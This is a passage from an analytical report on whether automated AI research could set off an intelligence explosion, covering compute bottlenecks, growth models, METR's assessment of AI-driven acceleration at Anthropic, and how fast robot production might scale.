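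Sceptics reply that the hardest part of the job is judging which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of expensive computing, which no automatic test can determine in advance. In Epoch AI's trials, the models struggled to turn research ideas into workable experiments. However, an AI company is an unusually good place to teach models this judgement, because it has records of its past experiments, including the failures, and staff who can tell a good research plan from a bad one.

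The trigger for an intelligence explosion is therefore automated AI research, which is a narrower achievement than knowledge-work AI because it involves one occupation instead of nearly all of them. A research department can also tolerate an error rate that would rule AI out of payroll, because a failed experiment wastes computing time but a wrong payslip harms an employee. AI could take over AI research before it could do the jobs of tax advisers and office managers. The opposite order is also possible if research judgement turns out to be harder for AI than most office work.

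Partial automation brings much smaller gains than full automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how these companies are gradually passing research, its review and the decisions about it to AI agents. The paper points out that a process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times faster, and if they keep a hundredth, it can go 100 times faster.

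Anthropic reports that around 80 per cent of the time in sessions with its Claude models is already spent waiting for a person to respond. Human steps account for more of the delay as the other steps speed up, so Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards handing the whole process to AI.

### What the copies could add

The number of human researchers grows slowly because people take decades to raise and train. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while total thinking by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's contribution can therefore look negligible until shortly before it becomes dominant. For example, if AI does 1 per cent as much research as people and its output grows 25-fold a year, it will do more than five times as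 much as people two years later.

This calculation assumes that enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Economists' standard model of research makes the same assumption, but Tadepalli (2026) objects to it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It is just as doubtful for copies of a mediocre AI.

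How serious this is depends on what kind of research drives progress. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Many competent copies of an AI system are well suited to finding small changes, but they might help much less with finding another breakthrough like the transformer.

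Copies also duplicate each other's work. Two teams may try the same idea at the same time, and identical AIs may be especially prone to this because they approach problems in the same way. If the speed of progress rises only with the square root of effort, 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. A company could reduce the duplication by assigning each copy a different problem and pooling the results, which is easier with software than with rival human teams.

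### Research with a fixed supply of chips

An idea for improving AI is of little use until someone tests it, and tests require chips. If a million AI researchers shared the computers of a thousand human researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

Economists describe two inputs that only partly replace each other with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

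F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. If K and L both start at 1, so does F. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are fully interchangeable. The further ρ falls below zero, the less either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

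If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits how far research effort can rise. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and F approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −1, unlimited researchers can raise research effort at most 2-fold, which would hardly count as an explosion. At ρ = −0.2, they can raise it up to 32-fold, so the companies could fit up to about three decades of research effort, at the old rate, into each year. That might be enough to reach superintelligence even though the acceleration would eventually stop.

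Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour and compute substitute for each other. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response. If σ is above 1, a fixed supply of compute does not put a ceiling on how much research additional labour can produce.

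Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The other model assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. This model gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

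The data aren't good enough to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took the split between research and training compute from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. They consider a software explosion plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which they think is fairly unlikely.

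Better researchers might also need less compute. If a developer can predict how a change will affect a large model by testing it on one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Human researchers already do this to some extent. The limit set by compute would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at choosing and interpreting small experiments. Some leading researchers are doubtful. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current compute would probably make less progress than it does today.

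In a middle case, extra researchers always help, but by less and less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a hundred times as many researchers with the same compute would make progress about 12.6 times as fast.

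### Whether each gain pays for the next

Improvements in AI may also become harder to find. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and after they have made the easy improvements, each further one takes more work. An explosion happens only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty. A simple growth model expresses the race:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

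S is the quality of AI software, dS/dt is the speed at which it improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much more progress extra effort brings, and duplicated work lowers λ. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them the companies hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to S. In units that make the two equal, the growth rate of software becomes:

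(dS/dt) / S = S^(λ−β)

Writers on the subject usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Small differences in r around 1 matter a great deal over time. With β = 1, each doubling of software quality takes 87 per cent as long as the last at r = 1.2, and 115 per cent as long at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take less than six years at r = 1.2 but about twenty at r = 0.8. The percentages depend on the individual values of λ and β, not just their ratio. With λ = 1 instead of β = 1, they are 89 and 119.

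Taken literally, the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that in real, finite systems, obstacles normally slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. The model is therefore useful for asking whether an explosion would start, but not for estimating how far it would go.

### Estimates of r

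Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who in 2025 put r between 1 and 4. Progress does not accelerate at the bottom of that range and accelerates very fast at the top. In Tadepalli's comparison, other researchers' central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

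Eth and Davidson's approach has several weaknesses. It starts when AI has taken over all AI research, so it doesn't cover the period when people still do some of the work. It also counts many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. And it measures how much less computing is needed to train a model of a given ability, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the cost of running them.

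Tadepalli tries to correct these problems by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that people still have to do would soon hold up research, while more capability without more efficiency would spread the same chips over more tasks, with no increase in the number of AI researchers.

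For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives r = 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the research work previously left to people. This gives a figure of 3.45 for capability, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

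He then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs come from noisy data about the past. The draws are more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency gains. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest gains, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the cost of running AI would therefore do more to settle the question than better data on what AI can do.

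The capability figure is probably the less reliable of the two. It assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. As the freelance projects showed, task length poorly predicts what models can do outside software. If the remaining work consists of judgement rather than long programming tasks, models with longer horizons may automate much less of it.

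The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input, although companies' supply of chips grew at the same time. Some of the progress he credits to researchers may be due to the chips, which would make the true r lower. The threshold for an explosion may also be higher than 1. It would be about 1.8 (1/0.55) if research effort follows Greenblatt's formula and compute is fixed. Of the central estimates in the comparison, only the one for language models, 1.89, exceeds 1.8.

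Tadepalli contrasts his approach with that of Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They also separate capability from efficiency, but they focus on measuring how strongly the observed quantities in the feedback loop respond to one another, instead of deriving those responses from a detailed theory of research tasks. Their method needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of historical data. In an earlier model, Cunningham and a co-author compare research to picking apples. AI can pick all the apples up to a certain height, and people have to pick the rest. Adding more AI pickers doesn't help with the high apples until AI can reach further.

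### Whether the gains reach every field

An AI that improved itself a thousandfold at programming and mathematics would still not be a superintelligence if it remained a poor manager. But its improvements could spread to other skills, because AI research can be about anything, including how to teach judgement. People learn to negotiate and run companies from slow, ambiguous feedback, so these skills can be learned, and a large number of AI researchers could look for better ways of learning them. OpenAI says its proof about unit distances came from a general-purpose model, which also suggests that improvements needn't stay within one subject.

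However, every loop needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, and this is much harder to judge for a business plan than for a proof or a program. A faster loop could therefore widen the gap Redwood Research found between AI's judgement and its ability to carry out long tasks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, though unevenly across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. AI could still be superintelligent while some fields advanced slowly, because superintelligence requires thinking better than people, not producing quick results in every field.

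An intelligence explosion confined to easily checked work might also stall. AI research requires judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust. If AI didn't improve at this, people would have to keep doing it, and their speed would limit the whole process. However, much AI research has a clear measure of success, such as a higher score for the same amount of computing. AI could therefore keep improving AI for some time using checkable skills alone, and this could produce a system far better at mathematics than any human but not yet able to run a shop.

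### The companies' own figures

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. Most of it came from AI companies, which chose what to publish and how to measure AI's contribution.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, about itself |
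| Days of AI agents' work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 (November 2026) | OpenAI, about itself |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff think they work with its best model | Up to 12 times (October 2026) | Informal staff polls |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, as of November 2026 people still set the broad direction of research and made the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. They add that in one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful task left for a person.

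Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. When code takes less effort to produce, programmers write a great deal that they would previously not have bothered with. One commenter discussing an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, says that easier coding lets people try more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. Likewise, 5.7 days of agents' work would be worth less than one human day if most of it went into ideas that an experienced researcher would have rejected at once.

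Surveys of staff are weaker still. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on such a survey. It criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and said that accurate answers to them were hard to get. By Greenblatt's formula, even a true twelvefold gain in every researcher's output would make software progress only about four times as fast if compute for experiments stayed the same.

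### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewing its staff and looking at unreleased models' scores. Their best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers consider anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

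The unreleased models make a considerable difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi points out that the acceleration is harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone. An earlier estimate based on fewer of the company's models was 1.7 times. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

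METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers are confident the training runs had not begun to grow faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, according to the summary of the findings in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

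Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He replied that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The conclusion has more weight than a company's statement about itself because METR reached it independently, but it still depends on data Anthropic supplied and a judgement readers have to take on trust.

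METR also lists reasons the figure could be wrong. The index of abilities covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training its main models. Once he accounts for that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. AI is still responsible for the rest in one sense, because it made the extra compute worth buying. But those gains required more chips, so they can't support an argument about progress with a fixed supply of chips.

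### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been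 crossed.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one statement is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. There is a case for acting on forecasts, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not published enough of its evidence for anyone else to assess its forecast.

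All this supports part of the argument for an intelligence explosion. AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, though people still direct the work. Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

However, the pace of research can double without an explosion. If r is below 1, a burst of automation can still speed research up this much for a while, until harder problems slow it down again. Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing throughout. Stronger evidence for r above 1 would be a pace that kept rising, from two times to three and then to five, while compute for training and experiments grew no faster than before. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress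 over the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Chips, power and the physical economy

If software progress can't sustain itself, how quickly AI reaches superintelligence depends on how many chips the world can make and power. Growth in computing hardware accounts for a large part of AI progress so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. If hardware growth stopped, better algorithms alone would increase it about threefold a year.

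Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and more compute for the rest. The time horizon METR measures has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If only algorithms improved, it would grow at 46 per cent of that rate and double about every 285 days. That would still be fast compared with most technologies, but a step that now takes two years would take more than four.

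Spending on hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, but it can't keep growing that fast for long. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 10,000, so a company that now spends $1 billion would be spending more than $9 trillion. Long before then, companies would run short of money, chip factories or electricity. New factories, power stations and transmission lines take years to build. A very capable AI could design a better factory quickly, but much of the work of building it would still be physical, such as pouring concrete and installing machines.

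Superintelligence may therefore depend on the physical economy, even though it is an intellectual achievement. The dependence is strongest if compute and researchers are poor substitutes for each other. General-purpose robots could eventually build the necessary infrastructure, but companies can't count on them if that milestone comes later. If software can improve quickly on existing chips, the physical economy would have little effect on the timing, because an intelligence explosion could finish before any new power stations opened.

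### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing methods, discovering a new kind of AI, and combining many AIs into a collective more capable than its members. Several of these routes could operate together.

Scaling needs the fewest new ideas. If present trends last until the end of the decade, effective compute will grow about a thousandfold, which would allow larger training runs, more copies of a model and longer thinking about each problem. It is unclear how much this would improve ability. Exponential growth in compute would bring only steady progress if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to compute. Past trends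 have predicted fairly well how models improve with more compute, but only over a limited range, and some of them no longer hold.

A new kind of AI could get around the limits of the present one, but nobody can predict when it will be discovered. Collectives need enough computing power to run many copies, and the copies must be organised well. Recursive improvement can begin before full automation. For example, AI can contribute by selecting or creating better training data for the next model, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening now.

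They also discuss frictions that could slow these routes. Developers may run out of high-quality data, although models could produce more by practising in simulations and in the real world. Current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade, which would hurt scaling most and make a new kind of AI more important. More advanced models may need so much computing power that companies can run only a few copies, which would weaken both collectives and the automated research that drives recursive improvement. Other uses of AI will compete for the same chips.

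Genewein and colleagues regard the size of each friction as an open research question and don't predict how long the transition will take. They think accelerating progress can't be ruled out, and they suggest society may face a series of large changes instead of a single jump when AGI arrives. On that view, even if superintelligence comes many years after knowledge-work AI, AI well short of superintelligence could transform one field after another in the meantime.

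## From thinking machines to general-purpose robots

People who expect general-purpose robots soon after knowledge-work AI reason roughly as follows. Robot bodies are already fairly good, and robots mainly lack skill, which comes from learning. AI researchers will soon build much better learning systems that need far fewer recordings of robots at work. AI engineers will redesign any hardware that falls short, and manufacturers will convert existing factories to build it. Robots will then take over making robots, so their number can grow without more human workers.

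Any of these steps could fail while the others hold, and they require different amounts of intelligence. Converting a car factory takes good management but not superintelligence, since people did it during the Second World War. Inventing a way for machines to learn as efficiently as children may take much more intelligence than a competent office worker has.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three kinds of acceleration. In an intelligence explosion, AI becomes much better at thinking. In a technology explosion, the extra thinking speeds up research in other fields, including robotics. In an industrial explosion, machines build more machines, so the number of factories, power stations and robots keeps growing. Unlike an industrial explosion, which requires moving ore, steel and concrete, an intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside existing data centres.

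In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to begin later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks than AI research and has fewer records to learn from. Robot technology also improves more slowly. They guess that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of perfect robots.

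Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, start their growth calculation when AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Other published estimates of robot growth also start from capable robots or full automation. These estimates therefore cover how fast capable robots would multiply, but not how long after knowledge-work AI the first one would appear. That delay depends on control, data and hardware.

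### Control and data

MacAskill and Moorhouse name control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots. They treat control as a problem that better algorithms and larger models can solve, and an intelligence explosion would supply both. As evidence that the hardware can be good enough, they mention a surgical robot that peels a quail egg under human control without damaging the membrane inside. But the example comes from a robotics company's paid advertisement, and surgical robots are expensive and specialized. Expert operators using the industrial arms in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test failed about one time in five.

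Knowledge-work AI could do much of the research on robot control, because roboticists spend a lot of their time at a computer, writing training programs, building simulations and diagnosing failures. But it would still need real robots for trials. If a laboratory owned 100 robots, a thousand AI systems doing research there would have to share them.

AI that learned more efficiently would ease the shortage of robot data. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. They assume that a model trained with 10^29 operations would be as capable as a person, whose learning takes about 10^24. The estimate compares computation rather than hours of practice, so it doesn't translate directly into robot data, but it suggests that today's learning methods are far from the best possible.

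Even part of that gain would change the outlook for robots. Goldberg estimated that robots are about 100,000 years of recordings behind chatbots. A method that learned a thousand times as much from each hour of recordings would need only 100 years of them, which 1,000 robots working around the clock could collect in about five weeks.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a learner. A large workforce of competent AI researchers might build one through many small improvements. If it takes a new idea as big as the transformer, general-purpose robots may not arrive until after superintelligence. Better learning also can't recover information that sensors never record, so if Brooks is right about touch, robots will need better touch sensors in their fingertips too.

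### Hardware and experiments

Davidson and Hadshar point out that the human body proves human-level physical abilities are possible, and they doubt that evolution has reached the physical limits. This doesn't show that engineers can soon build a good enough body out of motors and metal at a price a business such as a laundry could afford. They put the cost of a humanoid robot at $30,000 to $150,000, but cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40 per cent a year, faster than the 15 to 20 per cent the bank had forecast.

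Designing a better robot hand is mostly desk work, so knowledge-work AI could do it, but each design still needs a physical test. If it takes three months to build and test a prototype, ten generations take two and a half years, even if AI needs only a minute to design each one. Developers could test fifty versions at once and so need fewer generations. A superintelligence might need fewer still, because it could predict more of the results.

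The size of a technology explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of laboratories. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort, R, as:

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is thinking, P is physical labour and equipment, and 0.7 is roughly labour's share of US spending on research and development. If C grows 10,000-fold while P stays the same, R grows about 630-fold. Under this formula, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories.

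Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assume that different kinds of work replace each other much less easily. They model the whole economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With the same two inputs and shares as before, that elasticity gives:

R = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

Here even unlimited thinking raises research effort only about 3.3-fold until somebody builds more laboratories. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI's help with research makes the stock of ideas just 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. They think this is probably too low, because their model leaves out some ways in which automation and research speed each other up. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, so we can't yet tell from the data which formula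 is right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to get far more out of each laboratory. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and move people into them. For robot hands, though, simulation is least reliable at predicting what happens when fingers touch an object, which is where it would help most.

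### AI-directed human labour

AI can affect physical work before there are good robots by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the first stage of the industrial explosion. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they do, give them specific advice and coordinate whole projects. This stage needs only advances in AI's ability to think, so knowledge-work AI that can follow live video might be enough.

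Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. An online version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. The figure comes from multiplying three rough factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Within a firm, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
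- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** Office workers whose jobs AI has taken would move into physical work.

The third factor would require many workers to change occupation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, 62.2 per cent of US workers do knowledge work and the other 37.8 per cent do other work. Doubling the number of workers outside knowledge work would require about three-fifths of knowledge workers to switch. In the extreme scenario, employment in knowledge work falls by 21.5 per cent by 2030. Even if all those workers moved into other occupations, employment in those occupations would grow by only about 35 per cent.

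New manual workers also need tools, vans and machines, so doubling the workforce doesn't double output unless investment keeps up. Part of the best firms' lead may come from better equipment, which advice can't replace, although Davidson and Hadshar tried to allow for this. They also recognise that regulation and people's limited ability to adapt could slow the change, and that higher productivity might reduce workers' freedom. Tenfold therefore looks more like an optimistic case than a central estimate.

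A smaller gain could still bring general-purpose robots sooner, because millions of workers wearing cameras would produce the varied recordings of skilled physical work that robot developers now lack.

### Converting factories

Once a robot works well, companies have to make it in large numbers. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that humanoids cost about $100,000 each and that the industry makes perhaps 10,000 a year. He thinks car factories could switch to making robots, as car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

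Todd estimates the possible output by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 million tonnes. If the converted factories produced half that weight in robots, at about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million robots a year.

However, weight is a poor guide to how hard the parts are to make. Much of a car is simple metal, while a robot needs a precise motor, gears and sensors in almost every joint. If each robot had 30 powered joints, making 840 million robots a year would require about 25 billion sets of these parts annually. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore looks at component supply as well as factory construction times and the growth of comparable products.

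Production can grow very fast, as it did in wartime. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He thinks a similar effort could increase humanoid production about tenfold a year, but he calls these wild guesses. Wartime governments bought everything the factories could make, and the factories mostly built designs that already worked.

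Peacetime demand for robots could be weaker. Todd expects early robots to be clumsy, which may not matter much in a warehouse but would rule them out of many other jobs. Regulators may require robots to do better than people in some areas, as they have with driverless cars, and a public backlash could keep robots out of other areas altogether.

People converted factories without AI, so this step doesn't depend on superintelligence. Knowledge-work AI could speed it up by redesigning production lines and finding suppliers, but people would still have to install the machines.

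### Robots that build robots

The feedback loop closes when robots can do all the physical work of making more robots. Today machines need people to operate them, so a company that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gains less from each additional one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit, so twice as many factories could produce twice as much.

As in AI research, any work left to people would eventually limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar describe a set of factories that can collectively reproduce itself, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

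Davidson and Hadshar calculate in two ways how quickly such a system could double. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper prints "billion", evidently a typo). At that rate, factories take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

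The other calculation estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back a $100,000 price in five months. Building factories quickly is expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, but cheap AI office work shortens it to about a year. This calculation uses today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

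The paper doesn't settle on one result. Its main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, while its appendix ends with a few years. A standard growth formula shows why the answer is so sensitive:

T = ln 2 / (sA − δ)

T is the doubling time, A is how much a dollar of capital produces in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The manufacturing figures give A = 0.48. If 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and all output goes into new capital, capital doubles in 1.6 years. If only half of output goes into new capital, it doubles in 3.6 years.

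Factories also rely on power lines, mines and roads, which the manufacturing figures leave out. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the capital of the whole US economy is worth 3.5 years of output, so doubling it would take almost three years even if the economy reinvested all its output. That capital includes houses and shops, which robots don't need, so this estimate is probably too long for a robot economy.

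Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data on how much US industries buy from each other and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts that sets out his calculations, allows for construction times and resource depletion, and gives a doubling time of about two years when a moderate share of output goes into growth. A later part of the series considers cheaper, short-lived equipment and the best production methods of any period since 1947, which lowers his central estimate for the fastest possible doubling to between four and eight months.

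Binder's figures are for an economy that is already fully automated and organised around growth. Today's economy mostly serves consumers, so it would first have to expand the industries that make machines. Someone who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026) commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill nevertheless think the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for industry than for software. With a fixed supply of chips, software growth sustains itself only if software improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Automated factories can keep doubling just by building copies of themselves, so any improvement in efficiency accelerates their growth until natural resources run short.

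Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The last stage they describe is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, because small objects are faster to make. They treat days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time because fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks.

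The cost trends can't continue that far. In the most aggressive case, extending them until the Earth could hold no more robots gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is absurd for anything that has to mine and assemble materials. Energy may set a limit much earlier. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory needs time to collect enough energy to build its successor.

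### From 100,000 robots to a billion

The number of doublings, n, needed to grow from N₀ robots to N is:

n = log₂(N / N₀)

Growing from 100,000 robots to 1 billion requires about 13.3 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or 3.3 years at one every three months.

The starting figure of 100,000 is an upper estimate of all the humanoids ever made by early 2025. Davidson and Hadshar add about 27,000 Pepper robots, 19,000 Nao robots, 100 others and 53,000 social and companion robots shipped in 2022. The last group probably includes many robots they had already counted. Starting from the 46,000 Pepper and Nao robots alone would add only one doubling. Neither model can do a plumber's job, so the number of robots with physical general capability is still zero. Starting from an industry count of about 4 million factory robots would leave only eight doublings, but those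 machines mostly repeat programmed movements.

The doubling time matters much more than the starting number of robots. Starting with a tenth as many adds 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at one doubling a year. If each doubling takes two years instead of one, the process takes 13 years longer.

| Evidence | Time per doubling | From 100,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent doubling of the world's robots | 6 years | 80 years |
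| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | About 2 years | 27 years |
| Estimate by Davidson and Hadshar for full automation | About 1 year | 13 years |
| Fastest rate estimated by Binder | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 9 years |
| Tenfold growth a year, from Kokotajlo's wartime comparison | About 3.6 months | 4 years |

Only the six-year and two-year figures come from products mass-produced in peacetime. They describe an economy with human workers, so they may be too slow for one in which robots build robots. The faster figures are based on models or on the first years of a war.

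If the number of robots doubled every year, the world would have to make 500 million in the final year, which is within the capacity of Todd's converted car factories. If it doubled every three months, the world would have to make those 500 million in the final three months. That is more than twice what the converted factories could make in that time, so growth at that speed would also require a huge number of new factories.

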